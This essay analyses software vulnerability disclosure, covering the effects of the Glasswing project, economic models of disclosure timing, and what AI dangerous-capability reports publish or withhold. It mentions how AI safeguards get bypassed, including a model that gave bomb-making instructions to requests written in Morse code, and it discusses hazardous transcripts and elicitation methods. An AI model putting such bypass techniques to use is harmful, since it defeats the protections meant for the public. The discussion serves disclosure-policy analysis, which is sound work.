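Many participants limit or delay what they share. One waits until a patch exists and users have had a few months to install it. Another keeps weaponised code private for a year or two, and a third sends proofs of concept only to a national coordination centre. Some also distrust vendors. One rarely gives vendors the full code because other researchers said that code they had submitted appeared online a few days later. Another participant stopped doing such work after a complete exploit reached the wrong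 people and several organisations were attacked.

One study concluded that the vendor's response influenced what its participants published more than anything else. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft, received no useful answer and posted a script for it online. Microsoft released a patch three days later. The post may have prompted the patch, or Microsoft may already have been preparing it.

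The interviews show that a breakdown in communication can lead someone to publish, but a sample of 16 people is too small to estimate how often this happens. The researchers recommend that vendors acknowledge reports within 48 hours, assign a technical contact and give regular updates. A vendor that does this may prevent the release of some exploit code without any rule against publishing it.

### Checking a finder's claims

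Published detail also lets defenders check whether a flaw is real and as serious as its finder says. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger allow part of this check once the disclosure window closes and Anthropic publishes the hashed documents. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each document includes the flaw's location, its technical details, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the proof of concept. A matching hash shows that the document has not changed since it was hashed, but defenders still have to reproduce the flaw to confirm that the finding is correct.

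Even limited detail, without exploit code, can expose a problem. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. An organisation that used Claude's ratings to decide what to patch first would have treated many ordinary flaws as urgent.

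### Which firms received Mythos Preview

The largest recent gain for defenders came from access to a model, not from a publication. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 other organizations. They were the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and five large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. IBM joined in May. The partners could use the model, Mythos Preview, to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and many had been doing so for several weeks before the launch.

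Mosk compared these 13 organisations with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese firms from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join later. A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, stopped at the end of May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June without naming them.

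### How the comparison works

The firms with access might have disclosed more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. To allow for this, Mosk used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change at the comparison firms from the change at the firms with access over the same period and treats the result as the effect of access.

Before the launch, an average firm with access disclosed 29 flaws a month, while an average Chinese firm disclosed fewer than one. Subtracting one increase in numbers from the other would mean little, so Mosk compared proportional changes:

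effect of access = (after ÷ before, at firms with access) ÷ (after ÷ before, at comparison firms)

Suppose monthly disclosures rise from 30 to 78 at a firm with access and from 5 to 6 at a comparison firm. Disclosures grow 2.6-fold at the first firm and 1.2-fold at the second, so access multiplies them by about 2.2.

The answer is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Mosk checked this by applying the method as if the launch had taken place a year earlier and found no effect, as expected if the assumption holds.

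### What the firms found

Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws in the six months after the launch. Relative to large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, though that estimate covers just the first two months. Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's other models either, so Mosk also separated out the effect of an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6. That left an increase of about 63% for Mythos Preview. All three estimates point to a substantial gain, but "more than doubled" is not a precise measure of what Mythos Preview alone added.

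Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms. The average number of flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports.

Other software may have benefited too. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in these firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than before, and about two and a half times as many in software from other vendors outside China. The researchers seem to have moved to code where they faced less competition from Mythos Preview, although part of the fall may continue an earlier trend.

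### Why the exploited share fell

The share of flaws exploited within a month, initially 1.4%, fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a result Mosk calls "suggestive rather than established". Only 13 firms had access, so a few unusual ones could affect the result. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to appear late, a median of 175 days after disclosure, so few of those attacks show up within a month. In the comparison with large firms outside China, the one-month fall was not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, from 1.9%.

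The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because they exploit fewer flaws or because firms disclose more flaws that attackers ignore. The second explanation fits the data better. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 377 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited about 6.5, or 1.7%, within three months. Adding 36 disclosures a month at each firm brings the total to 845. If attackers still exploit 6.5 of these, the share falls to 0.8%.

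The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change is imprecise. The data rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall.

The same arithmetic explains why a smaller share of flaws were under attack when they became public. A firm that scans its own code will mostly find flaws that nobody has exploited, and adding these to the total lowers the share of zero-days. The number of zero-days, about four a month, did not clearly fall. The lower share is not evidence that defenders found flaws before attackers could, though they may have found some. Attackers had probably prepared most of their zero-day exploits before the launch, so any benefit from finding flaws first would take longer to appear.

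Mosk also counted flaws with public exploit code. Relative to the large firms outside China, their number rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably rise. Attackers may have limited time and choose only the most rewarding flaws, which would fit the model of work-averse attackers. However, the counts are too imprecise to show that the additional code did no harm.

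### Giving defenders a tool is not publishing it

Publishing a technique or an exploit gives it to everyone, whereas Project Glasswing let only selected firms use Mythos Preview to find flaws. Attackers could see the resulting CVE entries and patches, but they could not use the model to look for flaws that the firms had not yet found.

The firms with access and the comparison firms published broadly the same kind of information about each flaw. Anthropic did not ask some firms to release exploit code and others to withhold it, so the study can't show whether more detail would have helped defenders, or whether publishing the method used to find the flaws would have been safe. The study supports giving capable models to defenders first, which a developer can do while publishing very little about how the models find flaws.

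Mosk could observe when a vendor released a fix, but not when users installed it. Suppose a vendor fixes 60 flaws a month instead of 30, and half of its users install each update promptly. Those users are protected against twice as many flaws. The other half now have 60 publicly known flaws on their machines each month, instead of 30 known and 30 hidden ones. Whether they are worse off depends on how many of the hidden flaws attackers would have found anyway.

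The additional patches could also slow installation if administrators have to test and install each one separately, but they add almost no work if the vendor puts all 60 patches in one automatic update.

### When repairs fall behind

Large vendors seem to have coped with the increase so far. Mosk found no sign that the firms with access took longer to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Anthropic described a spring 2026 Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times as many patches as usual.

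But these measures cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Within a month of the launch, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, most of them still undisclosed. The increase Mosk measured comes to about 470 disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. Disclosure of the rest may be waiting on repairs.

Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, face a clearer shortage. Anthropic reports flaws to them separately from its partners' work. Openwall (2026) preserved the May totals, which we can compare with those Anthropic published in November.

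| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled while the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, the totals grew by about 21 reported flaws and three patched flaws a day. Both rates are approximate, partly because Anthropic removed duplicates from the later total.

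VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker count, with only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and just 15 of those fixes new since September. But the larger number counts candidates that Claude produced before anyone had checked them, so dividing 217 by it does not give a repair rate. The figures in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) allow a fairer comparison. They show 217 findings fixed and 4,866 others reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed.

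That is still far below Anthropic's 629 patches, or 12%. The gap has grown since Garrity's earlier count, when the ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed and Anthropic's summary gave 421. The summary has since gained 208 patches, while the ledger has gained 15. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic updates it in batches and withholds most details until a disclosure window closes. If so, VulnCheck's figure of 15 greatly understates recent repairs, but outsiders can't confirm the larger number from the published entries. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

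Checking findings takes up much of the time. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009 to be real, though the 6,009 include duplicates and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after such a review. Anthropic sent another 3,225 without one, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. VulnCheck objects that this leaves the checking to the maintainers. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 4,458 unpatched "flaws" therefore need no security patch, but someone still has to read the reports to find out which.

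The pressure of publication may speed up a vendor that is ignoring a flaw, but it does little for a maintainer who already has a backlog of reports. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 or 45 days, even if no patch exists. Unless repairs speed up or Anthropic reports fewer flaws, more of them will become public before users have a patch to install. Those users might still be able to switch off the affected feature or block suspicious files, but only if they know which feature is affected or what such a file looks like.

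## When disclosure helps more than it harms

Publishing a flaw protects people only if the faster repairs or better user defenses it brings outweigh the faster attacks. Legal scholars and economists have tried to state when that happens. Their models contain few measurements, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

### Swire's four cases

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that the effect of disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Both can range from a little to a lot, so two seemingly contradictory slogans can each be right in their own setting. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system should stay safe even if everyone knows how it works, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships.

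| | Disclosure helps defenders a little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: program code that many outsiders can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning that other defenders need but attackers could use |

Disclosing to everyone makes more sense when a publisher has to reach many users, cannot tell the honest ones from the rest, and cannot make them install anything. An army can warn its soldiers privately because it can identify them and order them to act. Project Glasswing is a case of information sharing, because Anthropic could name the firms it wanted to help.

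Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, used the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why openness usually helps computer security more than it helps armies. The first trespasser falls in, but later ones hear about it and walk around, so secrecy protects a defence best the first time attackers meet it. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, a post to a security mailing list, Swire (2004) wrote that people attacking computer systems commonly make many attempts, learn from each one and talk to each other. If anyone can feed thousands of faulty pictures to their own copy of the photo viewer, its maker can't hide the caption flaw for long.

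Swire used a variable, L, for how much attackers learn from each attempt, but rated it only as high or low. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that L is hard to estimate and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate. The PaperCut case shows how harmful a wrong guess could be today, since a defender who expected attackers to need weeks would have been wrong by the next morning.

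### A deadline for the vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long a body such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a patch. The coordinating body chooses the length of this protected period, and the vendor then chooses when to release the patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, while working slowly leaves users exposed to attacks. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, for example when angry customers leave. In simplified form:

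vendor's cost = cost of having the patch ready by a given day + λ × users' losses

society's cost = cost of having the patch ready by that day + users' losses

The vendor bears a share λ of users' losses, where λ is between 0 and 1. It will delay the patch another day as long as the delay saves it more than λ times users' losses from that day.

Suppose each day of delay in patching a flaw saves the vendor $10,000 and costs users $40,000. If the vendor counts 10% of users' losses as its own (λ = 10%), its share is only $4,000 a day, so it waits. If the flaw were public, attacks might cost users $150,000 a day. The vendor's share would then be $15,000, more than it saves by waiting. A vendor that knows when the flaw will be published will therefore have a patch ready by then, and users will avoid the larger losses.

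Arora, Telang and Xu found that software vendors left to themselves patch later than is best for society, and that neither immediate disclosure nor permanent secrecy is the best policy. In their model, a deadline helps mainly by threatening vendors with disclosure if they don't patch in time. This threat works only on vendors that could patch faster if they chose to, so it doesn't work on a volunteer with a backlog of reports.

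### When silence lets attackers accumulate

According to Nizovtsev and Thursby's *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, someone who finds a software flaw can also have good reason to publish it without a coordinator. In their model, each honest user and each attacker is equally likely to stumble on a flaw. An honest finder tells the vendor and then decides whether to tell the public too.

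If the finder of a flaw keeps quiet, other people continue to discover it. Each attacker who finds it starts attacking one randomly chosen system per period, where a period is the average time between discoveries. If the finder discloses the flaw, every attacker attacks at once. The damage is so obvious that the vendor issues a patch immediately, and the attacks stop permanently.

The outcome depends on four quantities:

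- W, the number of honest users
- B, the number of attackers
- δ, how much a loss one period from now matters compared with a loss today
- ε, how much the mass attack matters after the delay attackers need to prepare it, which is 1 if they need no time at all

Full disclosure is an equilibrium, meaning that no honest finder would do better by keeping quiet while the others disclose, when

(1 − δ) × (W + (1 − δ) × B) ≤ δ ÷ ε

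Universal silence is an equilibrium when

(1 − δ)² × (W + B) ≥ δ ÷ ε

If neither holds, some finders disclose and others don't. Nizovtsev and Thursby ran simulations with 2,000 people and δ = 0.99. When 200 of them are attackers and ε is 1, the left-hand sides are about 18 and 0.2, and δ ÷ ε is 0.99, so neither condition holds. About 4% of honest finders disclose. A ban on disclosure would make each honest user's expected loss almost five times as large, because secret attackers would keep accumulating and nothing would force the vendor to act.

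Faster rediscovery favours disclosure. If people came across the flaw 20 times as often, δ would rise to about 0.9995 and every honest finder would disclose it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses a different model, in which vendors disclose flaws by releasing updates, and similarly finds that doing so can be the best policy only when a hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. AI models that find flaws have made this search easier for anyone who can use them.

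Nizovtsev and Thursby's formula implies that publishing more detail makes finders less likely to disclose, although they write that it makes them more likely to, by bringing the attack sooner. In their example, about 10% of finders disclose if ε is 0.5, compared with 4% if it is 1. The formula's result also makes more sense, since a faster mass attack makes disclosure more harmful to the person considering it.

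In this model, disclosure can be better than silence only if a patch follows immediately. Without one, disclosure would permanently reveal the flaw to every attacker, while under silence the number of attackers who know about it would grow slowly. Honest finders also have less reason to publish if the vendor reliably patches within a fixed time, or if they can write a fix themselves. In the published version, *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby add that users benefit further when they can develop fixes without great effort, which is easier with open-source software.

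### Example: releasing exploit code on day 0 or day 90

The models have a common core, which a simple sum can show:

expected attacks = the sum, over all days, of unprotected systems × daily attack rate

In this invented example, a vendor releases a patch on day 0 for a flaw in 10,000 systems, and the number of unprotected systems halves every 30 days. Each day, attackers hit 0.1% of the unprotected systems if no exploit code is public and 1.5% if it is. This 15-fold difference is taken from the Cyentia Institute, and the example assumes that public code causes all of it, which probably overstates the harm of publishing.

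| Code released | Attacks before release | Attacks after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | 6,567 | 6,567 |
| Day 30 | 219 | 3,284 | 3,503 |
| Day 90 | 383 | 821 | 1,204 |
| Never | 438 | 0 | 438 |

Waiting until day 90 prevents about 82% of the attacks that would follow release on day 0, because only 1,250 systems are still unprotected by then.

Early release might frighten people into patching faster. If it doubled their speed, so that the number of unprotected systems halved every 15 days, release on day 0 would still lead to 3,322 attacks, nearly three times as many as release on day 90. Day 0 release would lead to fewer attacks than day 90 release only if the number of unprotected systems halved about every five days. To lead to fewer attacks than never releasing the code, that number would have to halve in less than two days. The Cyentia Institute's data showed no increase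 in patching speed.

Early release is easier to defend if public code raises the attack rate by less. If the code only tripled the rate, release on day 0 would lead to 1,313 attacks and release on day 90 to 547. For early release to lead to fewer attacks, patching would still have to halve the number of unprotected systems every 12 days, two and a half times as fast as before.

Waiting to publish also helps less if attackers don't need the researcher's code. Suppose AI lets every attacker work out an exploit from the patch within a day. The attack rate then reaches 1.5% on day 1 whether or not the researcher publishes, and withholding the code prevents only 140 attacks.

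If there is no patch, all 10,000 systems stay unprotected. Attackers make 10 attacks a day without public code and 150 with it. Releasing the code on day 0 leads to 54,750 attacks in the first year, releasing it on day 90 leads to 42,150, and never releasing it leads to 3,650. Waiting 90 days therefore prevents only about a quarter of the extra attacks that publication causes in that year, compared with seven eighths when there was a patch. Once the code is public, attacks continue at 150 a day for as long as people use the systems.

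Publication might still lead the vendor to release a patch sooner. In the earlier illustration of Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' estimate, disclosure cut the average wait for a patch from 100 days to 40. With these attack rates, publishing the code would result in 6,000 attacks (40 days at 150 a day) instead of 1,000 (100 days at 10 a day). Disclosure reduces the total number of attacks only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. Announcing the flaw without the code is more likely to meet that condition, since it pressures the vendor and gives attackers less to work with.

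### Shevlane and Dafoe's questions for AI research

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early model for writing text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two students who recreated the model criticized the delay, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a software flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several.

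Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had accepted the software comparison too readily. They proposed using four questions to judge whether each publication would help more than it harmed.

1. **Would attackers have learned it anyway?** They might discover it themselves or get it from other attackers.
2. **Can attackers use it?** Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it.
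3. **Can defenders use it?** A warning adds nothing if they already know of the danger, and some offensive knowledge has no defensive use. The design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.
4. **Does a fix exist, and will it spread?** A website's owner can repair it for everyone at once, while some repairs require millions of people to act.

Researchers often add that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because everyone in a field can make it at the same time. They suggest researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

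The argument that attackers already have the knowledge is stronger when they can buy it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examines how people can influence AI search engines' answers by planting posts online. The paper justifies publishing its measurements partly on the grounds that companies already sell this service. It leaves out the templates for generating the posts, which would have saved a manipulator money and effort.

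Shevlane and Dafoe's case against copying the disclosure norms of software security rests mostly on the fourth question. They describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems lock by lock in buildings all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing such a finding was normal, but locksmiths called it irresponsible.

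Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software. In one case, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software patch can fix. Detection programs might help, but an attacker can use a detector to select the fakes that it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

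### How well the argument holds up

The comparison overstated how easily software can be fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that programmers can often make a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that it spreads easily. That is true of a browser with automatic updates, but not of the routers that RondoDox attacks or the open-source projects that have patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some software is much like the locks. This weakens the contrast between the two fields but supports the reasoning behind it, because whether disclosure helps still depends on whether a fix exists and spreads.

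In 2020, the main worries about AI publications were fake text and fake voices, but many of today's reports describe what models can do to software. A Firefox update removes a flaw found by an AI model in the same way as one found by a person. The measurements from software security therefore apply directly to such flaws, but not to the reusable method used to find them.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defends the comparison with software for a different reason. Companies used to respond to security researchers with frequent legal threats and hostility, and today's disclosure procedures grew out of those conflicts. The terms of many AI products now discourage similar research, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings. The authors argue that outside researchers will continue their work even if developers ignore them, and that a clear disclosure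 procedure would increase trust and protect private information.

That is a good argument for letting outsiders test models and report problems, which coordinated disclosure also requires. It is a weaker argument for publishing every detail they find. Shevlane and Dafoe could accept the whole argument, since they object only to assuming that openness will favour defenders.

### How quickly software, safeguards and biology can change

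The time a repair needs differs far more between these fields than any publisher's delay could make up for.

| Weakness | Who can repair it | How the repair spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software with automatic updates | The vendor | To half of systems in about three weeks, for Google and Microsoft |
| A flaw in a device that nobody updates | The owner, in theory | Often never |
| A gap in the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own computers | The developer | To every user at once |
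| A gap in the safeguards of a model that people have downloaded | Each person who has a copy | Not to people who want the gap |
| People's lack of protection against a virus | Vaccine makers and health services | Over months or years, and for some viruses not at all |

Safeguards on a hosted model are the easiest to repair. Suppose a published trick for getting round them leads to 150 harmful uses a day, and the developer closes the gap after a week. That makes 1,050 harmful uses, which the researcher could have prevented by waiting to publish until the gap was closed. But closing one gap may leave others like it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the model's release. A filter updated to catch Morse code may still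 miss another code, and it can't take back instructions that people have already received.

Biological threats may have no equivalent of a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe note that HIV still has no vaccine, so publishing how to make a comparable virus would help attackers while giving defenders little they could use. They accept that publication may be worthwhile when researchers can develop a treatment fairly quickly.

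Swire's reasoning about repeated attempts also supports more secrecy in biology than in software. An attacker with a copy of the photo viewer can test a thousand pictures in an afternoon and learn from the failures without help. The novices in the laboratory trial had time for only a limited number of attempts in eight weeks. A published correction to a laboratory procedure could save a beginner weeks of failure.

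Biologists have restricted their own work before. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on combining DNA from different organisms, and the dispute that began in 2011 over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. It concludes that openness may not favour defenders against biological risks, and suggests giving researchers controlled access instead of publishing everything.

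### Four kinds of AI publication

The same four questions have different answers for a score, an elicitation method, a hazardous transcript and an exploit for an unpatched flaw. A hazardous transcript is the full record of a conversation in which a model gave dangerous help, such as instructions for growing a virus.

| Publication | Would attackers learn it anyway? | Can they use it? | What do defenders gain? | Does a fix exist and spread? |
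|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Often, by trying the model | Only to choose a model or a target | A warning, and grounds for preparing | There is nothing specific to fix |
| Elicitation method | Yes if it is simple, perhaps not if it took months to develop | Yes, with a strong enough model | The same method, for use on their own systems | For each flaw it finds, but not for the method |
| Hazardous transcript | Some of it, with effort | Yes, if the answers are correct | Little that the developer could not learn privately | For the safeguard, but not for the instructions |
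| Exploit for an unpatched flaw | Some will | Yes, at once | Proof, and perhaps a way to test their systems | Not yet |

Publishing a model's score helps attackers less than publishing other technical details, and it can still warn defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is most useful when defenders could not have guessed the danger. Defenders learn little from hearing that a model can write persuasive spam, but hearing that it can find flaws experts missed for 17 years gives them a reason to patch faster and hire more people. The score may also attract attackers to the model, which matters more if they can already access it.

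Elicitation methods, which draw more dangerous capabilities out of a model, are the hardest to judge. The Singapore Consensus warns that they could be sensitive to share, even though developers share an interest in learning how to test for such capabilities. Carlini and colleagues' prompt was simple enough that most attackers with a strong model would have thought of it, so publishing it probably helped them little. Publishing a set of tools that took months to develop and raises a model's success rate from 1% to 20% could help them much more. Defenders can use the tools too, but they have to repair every flaw they find, while an attacker needs only one. The publisher can improve defenders' odds by giving them the tools and a capable model first.

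A hazardous transcript contains the wording that got past the safeguards and the model's answer, and each needs a separate decision about publication. The wording loses its value once the developer fixes the safeguard, so delaying publication works much as it does for software vulnerabilities. The answer may stay useful for decades and can't be patched, so printing it with the wording removed would release the more lasting hazard. Sending the transcript only to the developer allows the safeguard to be repaired without publishing either part, but outsiders then can't check how dangerous the answer was. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that named reviewers, including one unconnected to the study, sign a public record of what its authors withheld.

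The software evidence applies directly to exploits against unpatched flaws, and it gives little support to publishing them immediately. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested how well AI models write exploits, including for real flaws that were not yet public. The researchers reported those flaws privately and published anonymised results, but withheld the targets, the exploit instructions, the patches and the records of the models' work. They acknowledged that this makes it harder for other researchers to rerun the tests.

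### No direct measurement of capability reports

No published study appears to measure misuse before and after a report on an AI model's dangerous capabilities. The judgements about all four kinds of publication are therefore inferences from software, laboratory trials and reasoning about repairs.

The closest available evidence on actual outcomes is old and weak. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model in November 2019, after nine months of releasing smaller ones, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI may have found no strong evidence because GPT-2 was harmless, because the delay worked, or because people misused the model where OpenAI could not see them. OpenAI also released working models, so even clear evidence of misuse would not have shown the effect of publishing only a written report.

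Evidence on related questions is limited too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviewed experiments on how much AI models help people who want to do harm and found few, with missing control groups and samples that were too small. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found many documented cases of criminals using AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious such cases are.

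Comparing the number of attacks before and after a disclosure would not show whether the disclosure increased misuse. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, and the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. The NCSC linked those attacks to cheap models and ready-made hacking frameworks, but nobody can tell from the dates whether Anthropic's report also contributed.

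AI companies that store conversations could run a better test by searching them for a particular elicitation method in the months before and after it was published, using the same detector throughout. From the change in that method's use, they could then subtract the change for similar methods that stayed unpublished, as Arora and colleagues did with secret flaws in their honeypot study. The count would leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers, because developers can't see those conversations.

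## What dangerous-capability reports reveal and hold back

Nobody has measured how much misuse capability reports cause, so developers have to weigh whether each part of a report may help an attacker against whether a reviewer may need it to check the developer's conclusion. The example in the table is a report on a test of whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus.

| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | What a reviewer could check |
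|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Little from a general description, but an outline of a plan from a full one | Whether the test measures the danger that matters |
| Test items | A list of the difficult steps, and help with them if the developer prints the answers | How hard and how relevant the questions are |
| Elicitation | Prompts and tools to use on this model or another | Whether a low score reflects low ability or weak testing |
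| Scores | A reason to choose one model over another | How close the model is to the developer's threshold |
| Human baselines | Almost nothing | Whether the model does better or worse than an expert |
| Transcripts | Wording that gets past the safeguards, and perhaps a correct answer | What the model actually did, and whether the grading was fair |
| Conclusion | A hint that the model is worth trying | Whether it follows from the rest |

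A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and what help they would need from AI. In a sample that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to copy, a small group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The group wants to make one of the pathogens that the US government restricts most tightly, and its main obstacle is laboratory technique. A reviewer can use this to check whether the developer's test measures help with laboratory technique, but an attacker learns little from it. If the developer named the pathogen, the method and the step at which people usually fail, the threat model would come close to a plan.

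*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to share such material. Participants favoured sharing general findings widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that the structure of a risk estimate may often be more useful to outsiders than the numbers in it. For example, if a reviewer knows that a developer multiplied the chance of obtaining a virus by the chance of growing it, the reviewer can look for a missing step without seeing either figure.

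### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that develop advanced AI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biology report into tiers by who should see them. An asterisk marks items whose tier may change with the results.

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone | The research question and scientific field, general methods, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested\*, example tasks\*, the method of analysis\*, the main findings\* and the study's limitations. For public benchmarks, the full methods and results |
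| 2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results\* and elicitation methods\* |
| 3. Only those who need the information to protect against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data and private test sets |

Under this sorting, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there. By this standard, the detailed methods of a human uplift study should stay private or within trusted networks, although the researchers who ran the novice biology trial published a good deal about theirs.

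The Frontier Model Forum is concerned about "attention hazards" as well as information hazards. A report can draw someone's attention to a model, weakness or method they would otherwise have overlooked, even if every fact in it was already public. Suppose there are 200 published ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and most no longer work. A report that mentions which one the testers used saves an attacker from trying the rest. The Forum's guidelines therefore advise against singling out models that are both good at producing harmful information and poorly safeguarded.

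The same guidelines also recommend naming a model that is already publicly available, because the attention can bring in outside security experts to work on the problem. But they advise evaluators not to publish information about a particular model's weakness if it could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a publicly available model with such a weakness.

The guidelines partly solve this problem by allowing evaluators to share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. That works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but copies that people have downloaded will be just as vulnerable 12 months later.

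Scientific publications seem to have encouraged at least one weapons programme. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The group set up a basic laboratory and began growing bacteria, but never carried out the large-scale attack it had planned. The case is evidence that people who want to cause harm read the literature and try to use its methods. It also fits the results of the novice trial, in which access to published methods was rarely enough to succeed. The al-Qaeda case is much weaker evidence about a capability report that mentions a danger but gives no method.

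### More detail when the news is good

Some experts the Forum consulted think developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the report contains little that could be misused, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, developers may publish the overall level of risk and keep most other details private.

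A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability could be false because the testers prompted the model badly. A full report would then show attackers which approaches the testers hadn't tried, but it would also show reviewers, who could warn the developer. Withholding the details would leave the mistake uncorrected until someone else discovered the ability.

When developers publish less because results are alarming, readers can learn something from the omission. Suppose 20 of 100 models cross a danger threshold, and developers leave example tasks out of the reports on 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. A report without example tasks then has a 69% chance (18 out of 26) of being about a dangerous model. The omission reveals nothing new if the developer states the level of risk anyway. Omissions matter more when they hint at narrower details, such as the branch of biology in which the model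 did well. A developer can avoid giving such clues by deciding what to publish before running the test.

### What three model reports left out

STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns half a point on each criterion for giving the listed minimum of information and a full point for giving more. The points measure how well a developer describes its tests, so a report can earn full marks for clearly describing a useless test.

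*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) used the checklist to compare spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but the reporting on any single test usually met far fewer. For example, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

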